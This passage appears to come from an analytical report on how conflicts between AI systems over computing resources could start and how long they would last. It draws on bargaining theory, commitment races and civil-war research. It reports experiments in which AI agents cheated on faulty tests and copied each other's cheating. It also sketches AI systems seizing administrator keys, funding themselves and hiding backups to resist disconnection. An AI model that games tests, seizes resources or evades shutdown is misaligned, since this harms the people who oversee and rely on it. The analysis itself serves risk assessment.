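The number of parties can also change the risk of incompatible commitments. Count the disputed chips in 100 lots of 1,000, and suppose A and B each commit, without seeing the other's choice, to demanding either 40 or 60 lots:

- If both demand 40, they share what is left and get 50 each.
- If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it demanded.
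- If both demand 60, they fight, and each ends up with 20 on average.

Let *h* be the chance that the other system demands 60. Demanding 40 is then worth 50 − 10*h*, and demanding 60 is worth 60 − 40*h*. The two are equal when *h* is one third, so in the mixed equilibrium, where both systems choose at random, each demands 60 a third of the time. Both demand 60, and therefore clash, in one case in nine, or about 11%.

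Suppose there are more agents, each in a separate dispute with every other agent, and each chooses one policy, 40 or 60, for all its disputes. At least one dispute ends in a clash if two or more agents choose 60. If each agent still chooses 60 a third of the time, the chance of a clash is 26% with three agents and 90% with ten.

These figures assume that the agents choose independently, that none can see another's demand before choosing, and that a clash harms only the two agents involved. If any clash instead spreads to the whole population and leaves every agent with 20 lots from each dispute, high demands become much riskier. The equilibrium chance of demanding 60 then falls to 1/(3(*n* − 1)), where *n* is the number of agents.

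| Number of agents | Chance of a clash if it harms only two | Chance of a clash if it harms everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 26% | 7% |
| 4 | 41% | 6% |
| 10 | 90% | 5% |

A large population might therefore have fewer clashes than a small one, but only if every agent sees that it would be dragged in and adjusts its demands correctly. Each clash would also do far more damage.

*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) analyses three or more parties dividing one prize. In each round, every party can try to bind itself to a minimum share, but the attempt may fail. If everyone has to agree, there is always a wasteful equilibrium in which all the parties make extreme demands and hope that the others' commitments fail. An equilibrium without delay exists only if commitments are reliable enough, and the required reliability rises with the number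 of parties.

If a deal needs the agreement of all but one party, the delay disappears. Whoever proposes the deal can leave out the party that asks for the most, so the parties compete to ask for less. This remedy is riskier when the party left out can fight. If four systems are equally strong, one might have a quarter chance of beating the other three combined. If fighting destroys a fifth of the chips, that system would get an average of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 of the original chips from a war. The other three would have to leave it at least 20,000 chips to avoid a war, even if they didn't need its agreement.

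People sometimes handle such commitments better than theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people divided 12 euros. In one version, both could bind themselves to a minimum before one of them made an offer. Most commitments were close to an even split, and in the later rounds the pairs lost almost nothing to deadlock, whereas without commitments they still lost a significant amount.

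An even split of 12 euros is an obvious choice, though. A's owners might think the chips should be divided equally, while B's owners might think each company's share should reflect how many chips it paid for. The experiment suggests looking for a division that all the parties already regard as natural. If there isn't one, the experiment's results are much less reassuring.

### The race to commit first

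If B learns that A has irrevocably demanded 60 lots, B's best response is to demand 40. Each system therefore gains by committing first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents that care only about consequences can be pushed into committing far too early. They would all be better off learning more about one another before committing, but each fears that a rival will use the time to commit.

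In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what a fair demand is, so each sees requests the other considers fair as bullying. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war.

The danger also depends on how long it takes to verify a commitment. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Suppose each system would lock in its demand at a random moment in the same hour, unless it had already verified the other's commitment. If verification takes ten minutes, the chance that both lock in is 31%. If it takes one minute, the chance is 3%. In a real race the risk would be higher, because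 both would try to commit at the start of the hour.

Kokotajlo argues that even capable systems could be this reckless, because they face pressure to commit early, before they have become wise about bargaining. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. A reader of the research agenda objected that smart agents could adopt a policy that makes threats against them unprofitable, so no rational rival would commit to a threat. But the rival might have committed earlier, when it expected them to follow a different policy. This reply seems right for systems that meet for the first time, though it is weaker for systems that have watched one another for years and have reputations to protect.

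### Why equilibrium play can't be assumed

The 11% chance of a clash between two agents assumes that each knows how often the other demands 60. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) drops this assumption. In the first of the model's two phases, the agents can think, develop new abilities, learn about each other's commitments, and bind themselves to some or all of a bargaining policy. The second phase begins once each knows the single policy the other has chosen. They then report their demands, and if the demands are incompatible, each does what its policy prescribes for a failed negotiation.

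By the second phase it may be too late to correct a wrong guess. Suppose A and B each think there is only a 10% chance that the other will demand 60. Demanding 60 is then worth 56 to each of them and demanding 40 is worth 49, so both demand 60 and are certain to clash. If each instead thinks the chance is 50%, demanding 40 is worth 45 and demanding 60 is worth 40, so both demand 40 and avoid a clash. Both systems calculate correctly in each case, but the risk of a clash could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on their beliefs.

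Repeated bargaining can teach people what to expect, but AI systems might have only one dispute of this size. Two copies of the same model might also share a wrong belief. They would then tend to make the same demand, so their choices would not be independent.

An agent may even have a reason to block information about other agents' commitments. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice does this so that Bob can't gain by committing first. If Bob does the same, each commits without knowing what the other has committed to.

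The model leaves out several things that matter in the data-centre example. It covers only two agents at a time, assumes that commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information, and doesn't represent the choices of the agents' human developers. Its main lesson for an assessor is that an equilibrium calculation gives only one possible result, so the assessor should repeat it with other beliefs the systems might plausibly hold.

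### Commitments with conditions attached

A system can protect itself without insisting on a fixed demand if its commitment depends on the other side's. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose each player sends a representative with the instruction "cooperate if the other representative has this same instruction; otherwise defect". If both players use this instruction, their representatives cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to another. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs for sharing secrets, described earlier, use the same idea.

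*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that doesn't require agents to read each other's code. Each agent proposes what it will do, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to accept the joint plan. The plan binds them only if they all accept. The agents learned through training when to accept, and they earned higher rewards than agents trained with several other methods.

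Requiring everyone to accept becomes a problem as the population grows. If each agent independently has a 90% chance of accepting, two agents will both accept 81% of the time, but ten will all accept only 35% of the time.

Conditions also can't settle which deal to accept. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides know that without a commitment they will probably both defect, so both can see that cooperating would be better. The dispute over the chips is different, as *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains for games of this kind. If A and B each expect the other to back down, each expects 60 lots and will refuse an even split, and both could be telling the truth about what they expect.

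### Keeping the demands but removing the damage

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however they would have bargained. It avoids the disagreement over what each side expected, because the parties don't have to agree on what would otherwise have happened.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate this with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each lets a representative decide whether to claim it. If both send armies to claim the desert, war leaves each country with −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if both hold back, each gets 1. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each country sends its army to claim the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out in one case in 16. The improvement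 works as follows:

1. Each country forbids its representative to raise an army. The representative can still claim the desert by sending the country's leader.
2. It tells the representative to treat two competing claims as if they were worth −3, although without armies each country would really get 1.
3. Both instructions apply only if the other country gives its representative the same ones. Otherwise an unarmed country could be invaded.
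4. The representatives now face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, they now make competing claims without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3.

With the equilibrium odds above, each country's average result rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries can see that they are better off without knowing these odds, as long as they believe that their representatives will ignore options that are always worse and will play two games with the same structure in the same way.

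The second belief may be false for AI agents. A's system might start claiming more often because competing claims no longer harm its owner. An assessor can test this by running both versions many times with the actual systems and comparing how often the high demand occurs in each.

A **surrogate goal** does something similar for threats. Suppose B threatens to wreck one of A's sites unless A hands over 5,000 chips. Before any such threat, A could build a successor that cares slightly more about a particular useless file than about the site. If B can verify this, and deleting the file is easier than wrecking the site, B will threaten the file instead. The successor gives in exactly as often as it would have over the site, so B loses no bargaining power. If B carries out the threat, it destroys only a file that has no value under A's original goals. This probably wouldn't work against a spiteful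 B, which might prefer to wreck the site because that does real harm.

In a **simulated conflict**, A and B keep their original demands but agree to accept the result of a simulated war if they can't settle. This avoids the destruction of a real war but, as with a lottery, works only if the loser is unable or unwilling to start one afterwards.

**Renegotiation** also leaves the original demands unchanged. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé design programs that propose better outcomes when their demands clash and adopt one if their proposals match. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, one version leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded. With that version, each system in the 100-lot example would get at least 40 lots after a clash instead of 20.

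Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show how an outsider could help through something like an insurance contract. Suppose A and B agree that if both demand 60 lots, they will give 60 to an outsider instead of fighting. Each will keep 20, the same as after a fight, so their reasons for choosing 40 or 60 don't change. If the outsider expects a clash one time in nine, it might pay them almost 60/9, or about 6.7 lots, in advance. That could leave A and B each about 3.3 lots better off whatever happens. However, the outsider would profit from a clash and might try to cause one.

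Most of these schemes need commitments that the other side can check before it acts. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements that use commitments people can verify afterwards, which may be easier to arrange.

### Why systems might refuse a safe improvement

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that capable systems would probably adopt one of these schemes if everyone gains, but it worries that early AI systems or their developers could rule out the option by mistake.

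Agents may demand more because they expect a clash to be harmless. Suppose A and B have a scheme that turns a clash into an even split 70% of the time but fails the other 30%. If both demand 60, each expects 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41 lots. Giving way would get it only 40, so both always demand 60. They now fight in 30% of cases instead of 11%, and each is worse off than without the scheme. If they had kept making the high demand only a third of the time, fights would have fallen to about 3% of cases.

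An agent will therefore want to know that joining a scheme won't lead its rival to demand more. The research agenda calls one version of this condition participation independence, meaning that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins. To check this, an assessor needs evidence of what the agent would have done if the other side had made the opposite choice. If the agent is an AI system, the assessor can run copies of it under both conditions, provided that the copies can't tell they are in a test.

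Agents might also insist on different schemes. If A wants a simulated war and B wants an even split after any clash, they have a new bargaining problem. Developers could also prevent such schemes, for example by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. A developer might reasonably refuse, since a system could present a harmful change of values as a surrogate goal. Having humans approve a specific surrogate goal in advance would be safer.

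### Alliances can prevent a war or enlarge it

Unlike Chupilkin's agents, four AI systems could form alliances. Suppose each holds 25,000 chips, all are equally strong, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the fighters' total strength. Striking first adds 0.2 to that chance, and a fight destroys a fifth of the fighters' chips. If A attacks B and the others stay out, A has a 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 chance of ending up with the 40,000 chips left from their combined 50,000. A therefore expects 0.7 × 40,000 = 28,000 chips, more than the 25,000 it already has.

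If C has promised to defend B, A's chance of winning falls to about 0.53. Even if A would take only B's chips, it now expects about 21,000, so it stays at peace. But if D has promised to fight beside A, A's chance returns to 0.7 and it again prefers to attack. The two alliances cancel out in their effect on A's chance of winning, but the war now destroys 20,000 chips instead of 10,000.

Alliances can also change who gets drawn into a dispute. Suppose each of the six pairs of systems has an independent 5% chance of fighting. Without alliances, the chance of at least one war is 26%, and any particular system has a 14% chance of being in one. If the systems form two alliances of two, and allies settle their own disputes, only the four pairs on opposite sides can start a war, so the overall chance falls to 19%. But any war then involves all the systems, so each system's risk rises from 14% to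 19%. In 1914, a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew in Germany, Russia, France and Britain within about a week, partly because of alliances. A war with more parties may also last longer.

AI systems could set up their alliances to respond automatically to an attack, which would make their promises of help more believable. But a false report of an attack could then spread a conflict before anyone could check the report. An alliance that first offers the victim backup hardware and power would be less dangerous than one that immediately attacks the accused system. Secret alliances are worse still, because they can't deter a potential attacker that doesn't know about them.

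### When one agent copies another

Most of the calculations above treat the agents' choices as independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In 17 experiments, AI agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. They could report the fault or submit correct code that failed, but the instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test.

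Among agents working alone, 7% cheated in this way. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected all but one of the cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating didn't always persist. About 80% of the agents in the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted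 cheat.

This is only indirect evidence about violence. Cheating on a test harms no rival and invites no retaliation, and the shared record showed agents how to pass a problem they otherwise couldn't. Copying a high demand would also usually be a mistake, since the best response to a demand for 60 is to ask for 40. Still, if one system seized some chips and nobody reacted, the others might learn how to do it and that they could get away with it. Vaid found that warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than afterwards, so quickly condemning and reversing a first seizure may help.

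### Counting the parties to a real dispute

A party is anything that can decide for itself to fight, so copies of A count as separate parties only if they can act separately. A system and its owner might also count as two if either could start a fight without the other. Where the number is unclear, the assessor should work through the dispute with both a low and a high count. The assessor should also find out which parties have promised to defend one another.

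Next, the assessor should list every binding demand and add them up. Suppose A's owner has promised its investors at least 40,000 chips, B's owner has contracts that require 35,000, and a law entitles the ministry to 30,000. These demands total 105,000 chips, before counting any for the fourth system. For each demand, the assessor needs to know who can change it, how quickly, and whether the other parties can verify the change.

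The assessor could then give the actual systems the choice between 40 and 60 lots, in groups of two, three and four, including groups that mix different models. Varying how much each system loses in a clash would provide the information that Chupilkin's ranking leaves out. If the systems make more high demands as the group grows, group size is changing their behaviour as well as adding parties. The systems are at least taking the danger into account if they make fewer high demands when a clash would harm everyone.

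The fourth system's commitments may be the hardest to undo. If its start-up programmed it never to give up the chips it was using, there may no longer be anyone with the authority or the passwords to change that instruction.

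## Estimating how long fighting would last

A demand that nobody can withdraw could keep a conflict going as well as start one. If the earlier checks suggest that fighting is likely, the assessor also needs to know whether it would end within days or drag on. Civil wars vary widely in length. Of the 128 that Fearon studied from 1945 to 1999, a quarter lasted two years or less and a quarter lasted at least 12. About 2.3 began each year and 1.85 ended, so the number of ongoing wars grew. By 1999 the wars still in progress had lasted almost 16 years on average.

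### Which civil wars last longest

Twenty-five of the 128 wars were still under way when the data ended. Fearon used a statistical method that allows for unfinished wars and estimated a median duration of 7.1 years. He then sorted the wars by length and looked for common features among the shortest wars and among the longest.

| Type of war | Number | Estimated median | Median for other wars |
|---|---|---|---|
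| Coups and popular revolutions | 22 | 2.1 years | 9.0 years |
| Wars against colonial empires | 13 | 4.7 years | 7.6 years |
| Wars over settlers' land or local resources | 21 | 23.2 years | 5.8 years |
| Rebels funded by contraband | 17 | 28.1 years | 6.0 years |

In a typical land war, an ethnic minority at the edge of a country fights migrants from the dominant group and the state that supports them. Contraband wars involve goods such as opium, diamonds and cocaine. Ten of the 17 contraband wars were unfinished, so their median length is partly an extrapolation.

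When Fearon considered these factors together, coups and revolutions lasted about a third as long as wars with none of the listed features. Land wars lasted about three times as long, and contraband wars about 2.6 times. Ethnic diversity, income and democracy had no clear effect of their own. Deadlier wars seemed to end sooner, but that pattern disappeared once he accounted for the other factors, so heavy damage gives an assessor little reason to expect a quick end.

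These results probably look stronger than they are, because Fearon found the categories in the same data he used to test them. He acknowledges that he should have set aside a third or half of the wars for a separate test. The list also leaves out coups that killed fewer than 1,000 people, so a typical coup attempt is probably far shorter than 2.1 years.

### Later tests

Political exclusion may explain much of what Fearon attributed to disputes over settlers' land. In *Ethnicity, the State, and the Duration of Civil War*, Wucherpfennig, Metternich and colleagues (2012) followed 290 rebel groups from 1946 to 2005 and found that these disputes had no significant effect on how long wars lasted once they accounted for exclusion. Of the 30 cases they coded as land wars, 28 involved ethnic groups that the state had shut out of power. Half of the rebel groups fighting for excluded people stopped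 within about 4.5 years, compared with 1.5 years for groups whose people had a share of power.

Natural resources have been a better predictor of duration. In the same study, valuable resources in the conflict zone lowered a group's chance of stopping at any given time by about 30%. Lujala (2010) found that gemstones, oil or gas inside the conflict zone doubled a conflict's duration. Oil and gas had this effect even where nobody had started producing them, so rebel income can't be the whole explanation. Fearon also suspected that rebel income didn't fully explain the link between oil and the outbreak of civil war.

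How rebels earn money may also matter. *A Closer Look* (2017) found that contraband was the only resource measure robustly linked to duration. Conrad, Greene and colleagues argue in *Rebel Natural Resource Exploitation and Conflict Duration* (2019) that smuggling helps rebels resist more than extortion does, because it leaves them flexible and mobile. Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom found in *On the Duration of Civil War* (2004) that wars became shorter when the prices of a country's commodity exports fell. Unlike Fearon, they also found that low income made wars longer.

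### Why a costly war can continue

After several years of fighting, both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength. Fearon therefore doubts that private information explains the longest wars. He instead proposes a commitment problem like Powell's, in which a government that is weak now can't credibly promise to honour a deal on regional autonomy once it recovers.

In an example with chips, A takes the government's place and controls all 100,000 chips. A is usually too strong to attack, but in one month out of 50, on average, an outage or lost contract weakens it and B can start a fight. Each month of fighting gives each side a 1% chance of outright victory. If B wins, it keeps the chips for good. If A wins, it controls them until the next time it is weak and B attacks. Both systems value a payoff next month at 98% of the same payoff this month, and permanent control of all the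 chips is worth 1.

Suppose first that neither system gets anything from the chips while they fight:

- When A is strong, it can take everything and accept a fight the next time it is weak. This is worth 0.58, so A will break any deal that leaves it with less.
- When A is weak, B can expect 0.28 from fighting. It will refuse any deal worth less than that.

These demands add up to less than 1, so a lasting deal is possible. Now suppose B can earn 40% of the chips' full value during each month of fighting. B's value from fighting then rises to 0.51. The two demands add up to more than 1, so no deal can satisfy both, even though a war would leave the systems with only about 0.65 between them.

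B still wants peace in this example. But because of the income, A must offer B more, which increases what A gains by breaking the deal after it recovers. If A were weak one month in 10 instead of one in 50, a deal would again be possible, because A couldn't expect to cheat for long without being punished.

The average length of the war depends on how decisive the fighting is. If each side has a 1% chance of victory every month, the war lasts 50 months on average. If each has a 25% chance, it lasts two months on average, though the sides are still evenly matched. Fearon uses this difference to explain why coups are short and rural insurgencies are long. A coup either sets off a wave of defections or collapses, while guerrillas can avoid defeat for years without coming close to victory. If both sides earn enough during a war, they may continue it even when neither can win.

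In this model, wartime income affects whether a settlement is possible, not how long the fighting lasts. Fearon links it to duration by assuming that unexpected events are less likely to make a deal possible when the two sides' demands are far apart. He presents the argument as a conjecture that fits the record.

### Why accepting an offer can be dangerous

Many long wars end in settlements, often after the sides seem to have learned something from fighting. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) offers an explanation that combines private information with a commitment problem.

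Suppose A doesn't know whether B is weak enough to destroy. A would like to make a low offer that only a weak B would accept. But accepting would reveal B's weakness, and A could then cut the next offer to what a weak B would get from fighting. Economists call this the ratchet effect. To get a weak B to accept, A would have to offer so much at the start that a strong B would also accept and then go back to war.

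A therefore makes offers that it expects B to refuse, and fights to see whether B survives. The longer B survives, the more likely it is to be strong. Eventually A makes an offer that even a strong B would accept, and the war ends. In the earlier single-offer example, a weak party could accept safely because nobody could change the terms afterwards.

A goes on fighting as long as it thinks the probability that B is weak is above

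(A's discount rate × value lost by fighting) / (rate at which A can destroy a weak B × B's income while fighting).

Suppose A gets 30% of the chips' value during fighting, B gets 20%, and the other half is lost. A discounts the future by 1% a month and starts 60% sure that B is weak. If destroying a weak B takes ten months on average, the threshold is (0.01 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.2) = 0.25. A fights until B's survival has lowered A's estimate that B is weak to 25%, which takes about 15 months. The table applies Fearon's formulas to other cases.

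| Average time needed to destroy a weak B | Longest possible war | Average war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 months | 2 months |
| 5 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 20 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 40 months | No war | No war |

Wars last longest when B is moderately hard to destroy. B soon loses if it is easy to destroy, and if it is very hard to destroy, A makes a good offer at the start because fighting isn't worthwhile. Wars also last longer when fighting is less damaging, because A loses less by continuing to test B.

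The argument depends on A having most of the bargaining power once it knows B is weak. If a weak B could still expect decent terms, A might be able to learn B's strength from how B responds to an offer. A third-party guarantor like those Walter studied could also help by holding A to its original offer. Fearon doesn't claim that the ratchet effect explains more wars than simple commitment problems or overconfidence do.

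### Parties that can block a settlement

More parties can make a war longer as well as more likely to start. *Testing the effect of veto players on duration* (2012) counts a party as a veto player if it has its own aims, a cohesive organisation and enough strength to continue the war alone. In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, Cunningham (2006) argues that more veto players should prolong a war because fewer agreements are acceptable to everyone, each party's strength is harder to judge, alliances shift, and each party has an incentive to hold out for better terms.

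*The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (Cunningham, 2011) reports that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last 13 years as a war with two. Oxford University's politics blog reports from the same research that adding one veto player can cut the chance of a war ending at any given time by two-thirds. If that chance is otherwise constant, a cut of that size triples the war's average length.

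Wucherpfennig and colleagues found a much smaller effect. In their data, each additional rebel group made a group about 17% less likely to stop fighting, and this result was not statistically significant. But they counted every rebel group active at the start of a conflict, including any too weak to block a settlement, and measured how long each group fought instead of how long the whole war lasted. Their result is a reason not to rely on the two-thirds figure, but it doesn't rule out a large effect from parties that can keep fighting alone.

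Outside help also seems less effective when more parties are fighting. United Nations peacebuilding succeeded in 10 of 16 two-party wars but 3 of 11 wars with more parties. If the number of parties made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in 13.

An outsider can also be a veto player. Cunningham (2010) found in *Blocking Resolution* that wars lasted substantially longer when other states intervened to pursue their own aims. In the dispute over the chips, an owner who wants to ruin a competitor could keep a fight going after both AI systems had found terms they could accept.

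### Guerrilla and conventional wars

The length of a conflict is also related to how the parties fight. *Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2012) divides civil wars since 1944 into three types. The averages below cover only wars that had ended.

| Type of war | How the sides fight | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Both use heavy weapons and hold clear front lines | 40 months |
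| Lightly armed on both sides | Neither has much heavy weaponry | 49 months |
| Irregular | Lightly armed rebels avoid battle with a stronger army | 113 months |

In a simple comparison, irregular wars lasted about 3.3 times as long as conventional ones. The ratio fell to about 1.9 after controlling for factors such as terrain, income, population and army size. In a second data set, with similar controls, it was about 2.1. Wars after 1990 were shorter, even among wars of the same type.

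Irregular war depends on one side being much weaker, so fighting between AI systems of comparable power looks more like the two shorter types of war. Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009) likewise argue in *It Takes Two* that wars with strong rebels tend to be short, while weak rebels can hold out for a long time if they operate far from the government's centre of power. Wucherpfennig and colleagues found that rebels about as strong as the government were roughly 50% more likely to stop fighting at any given time than weaker rebels, though the evidence was marginal.

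Short wars can be severe. Conventional wars killed an average of about 3,000 people a month in battle, compared with about 1,260 in irregular wars.

### When AI systems might resemble plotters or rebels

Applying these findings to AI systems requires inference. The number of years human wars last is of little use here, but the reasons some wars last longer than others may still apply.

Suppose a single program assigns all 100,000 chips, and whoever holds its administrator keys can lock everyone else out. A contest for the keys would resemble a coup. One successful move could settle it, and the data-centre staff might quickly start following whichever system seemed to be winning. As in a coup, bargaining beforehand would also be difficult, because if A revealed that it could seize the keys, the others would change them.

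The resemblance to a coup ends if the losers can keep fighting. In Fearon's model, plotters whose coup fails are dead or in jail. An AI system that lost the keys but still had 50,000 chips elsewhere could fight on, so the seizure might only be the start of a longer conflict.

The system whose start-up closed could be more like a self-funded insurgent. It might sell services online and use the income to rent chips from many hosting companies. It could then keep operating during a conflict, and its rivals would have to offer it more to stop fighting. By analogy with smuggling, income spread across many customers and hosts should be harder to cut off than income extracted from a single site. But unlike a guerrilla, who can live off the land, an AI system needs electricity, chips and network access. If the hosts can identify the system and are willing to disconnect it, it is much less like a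 self-funded insurgent.

Backups would make victory harder to complete. Suppose A attacks B once a month, and each attack has an independent 80% chance of destroying each of B's backups. Because B replaces any backups it loses, A must destroy them all in a single attack.

| Number of B's backups | Chance that one attack destroys them all | Average time to destroy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.25 months |
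| 5 | 33% | 3 months |
| 10 | 11% | 9 months |
| 20 | 1% | 87 months |

Copies that share a password or a software flaw would not be independent, so 20 backups might protect B no better than one. A backup also can't fight without chips to run on. The assessor should therefore distinguish how long B could survive as a stored file from how long it could keep attacking.

Copying also makes losses easier to bear, because B can restore a destroyed copy for far less than it cost to train the original. By itself, this should make wars longer. But if the backups make B very hard to destroy and A knows it, then going by Fearon's later model, A may concede at the start. If the backups are hidden, A might instead fight for a long time to find out how many there are.

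### What machine speed would change

If AI systems can attack, recover and attack again within an hour, 50 rounds of fighting would take about two days, instead of 50 months at one round a month. This is the best reason to expect their conflicts to be short. However, AI systems may not be able to speed up every part of a conflict. Software can restore a copy in minutes, but replacing a wrecked electrical transformer or getting new chips could take months. A conflict might therefore begin with a very fast exchange of attacks and continue as a slow contest over repairs and supplies.

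Faster bargaining wouldn't necessarily shorten a war. In Fearon's later model, the war can still be long when the time between offers is close to zero, because A can also cut its offer almost immediately after B accepts.

Faster fighting could shorten a war but also make it harder to avoid. In the earlier commitment example, raising each side's monthly chance of victory from 1% to 10% cuts the average war from 50 months to five. But B's value from fighting rises from 0.28 to 0.58, even without any wartime income, and A's demand when it is strong rises to 0.66. As a result, a lasting deal is no longer possible.

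### Classifying a possible conflict

The assessor could classify a possible conflict as likely to be short or long in six steps:

1. Decide what would count as the end. A lull isn't enough if both sides are using it to rebuild, so the required period of quiet should be longer than the slowest important repair.
2. Find out whether one target would decide the outcome, and whether a system that lost it could keep fighting from elsewhere.
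3. Run simulated attacks to estimate the chance that either side would finish the other in a single round, allowing for restored backups. Dividing 1 by that chance gives the average number of rounds. Multiply by a realistic time for each round, including physical repairs.
4. Estimate what each party could earn during the fighting and who could cut off that income.
5. Count the parties that could continue alone, including owners and outside supporters with their own aims.
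6. Ask whether a party that accepted an offer could rely on its terms afterwards.

A conflict is likely to be short if one round would probably settle it and the loser couldn't recover. If a decisive victory is improbable in any round and at least one party can pay for its own fighting, the conflict is likely to be long. A long conflict is also more likely if several parties can each block a settlement or if offers are unreliable. When some evidence suggests a short conflict and some suggests a long one, the assessor should report both estimates instead of averaging them.

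Some observations should change the classification:

| Observation | Revised expectation |
|---|---|
| A defeated system returns from a hidden copy | Longer |
| Hosts freeze a system's accounts and refuse to rent it more chips | Shorter |
| Another party joins and could continue alone | Longer |
| One flaw turns out to affect all of a system's backups | Shorter |
| A party accepts an offer and its rival immediately demands more | Longer |
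| An outsider takes control of the chips and can enforce the agreed division | Shorter |

How long a war has already lasted is a less reliable guide to how much longer it will last. Fearon found that wars became slightly more likely to end with each year, after controlling for the type of war. But a study summarised by GSDRC, a development research service, found that the chance of peace rose for the first two years and then fell. If an AI conflict has lasted longer than expected, the assessor should find out why the losing side survived before extending the estimate.

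## Three worked assessments and the safeguards that change them

The three populations below are hypothetical, and every number describing them is an assumption. They illustrate how an assessor could run the checks and which verdicts a safeguard might change.

- **Company agents.** Ten companies' agents trade computing time on a shared platform that blocks any attack it can detect.
- **National systems.** Three rival governments each run one system. They dispute next year's output of the only factory that makes the most advanced chips.
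- **Autonomous systems.** Two hundred systems without owners rent hardware wherever they can, and no authority polices them. Each keeps ten cheap backups.

A round lasts three months. Combined overconfidence is the amount by which the sum of two rivals' estimates of their own chances exceeds 1.

| | Company agents | National systems | Autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of fighting (*d*) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
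| Power shift per round (Δ) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Combined overconfidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Threshold for either, *d*/(1 − *d*) | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Gain from striking first (*f*) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Threshold for striking first | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

A population fails a check if at least one party would have a reason to fight. That doesn't mean the party will.

### Ten companies' agents

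The company agents easily pass the check on power. Even a shift in power twenty times as large would give none of them a reason to attack. They also pass the check on private information, since they could be overconfident by a combined 43 points and still find a deal. Striking first would gain them little. Computing time is easy to divide, and the companies can pay each other for anything they can't split.

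They pass on enforcement only if nobody can abuse control of the platform, as the cheating host did in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulation.

The number of parties is the weakest point, because when ten agents choose their demands independently, at least two will often clash. Here a clash would probably end in a cancelled trade rather than a fight, so the verdict is borderline. The host can disconnect an agent within minutes, so any violence should be short unless the owners continue the fight from their own data centres.

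The platform may contribute less to peace than it seems to. If it closed, the agents would still transfer power and share private information as long as fighting would destroy 30% of what they want.

### Three national systems

All three national systems normally grow in capability by a factor of 1.5 each round. Next round, country X will open a huge data centre, and its system will instead grow by a factor of 3.5, in that round only. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined capability, X's chance of beating either rival, Y or Z, will rise from 0.50 to 3.5/(3.5 + 1.5) = 0.70.

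Y can expect 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 from fighting now. After the shift, X could take 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 by force, leaving Y at most 0.405, which is less than Y can expect from fighting now. The X–Y pair therefore fails, and so does X–Z. Y and Z grow at the same rate, so their own pair passes. The failure is narrow, because Y would have no reason to attack if fighting destroyed 17% of the value instead of 15%, and nobody could estimate *d* that precisely.

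The other checks give mixed results:

- Private information is borderline, with 15 points of overconfidence against a limit of 18. In the two pairs that include X, it also adds to the effect of the power shift.
- The chips are divisible, unless a government has told its voters that it must have all of them.
- Enforcement fails, because no outsider could punish any of the three.
- An alliance wouldn't help. Y and Z together have a 0.67 chance against X now and would have 0.46 next round, so they would have a reason to attack early as a pair.
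- A fight could be over in days if it turned on a single target. Otherwise it would probably be long, since each government can pay for its own side and block a settlement.

### Two hundred autonomous systems

The autonomous systems have no enforcer, and they fail on both power and private information. The shift in power is 0.10, which exceeds the threshold of 0.05, and their overconfidence is 20 points, which exceeds the limit of 5. Their rented hardware is easy to divide. Nobody has tested them for spite, but if each valued a rival's loss a quarter as much as its own gain, the bargaining range would shrink from 0.05 to 0.03.

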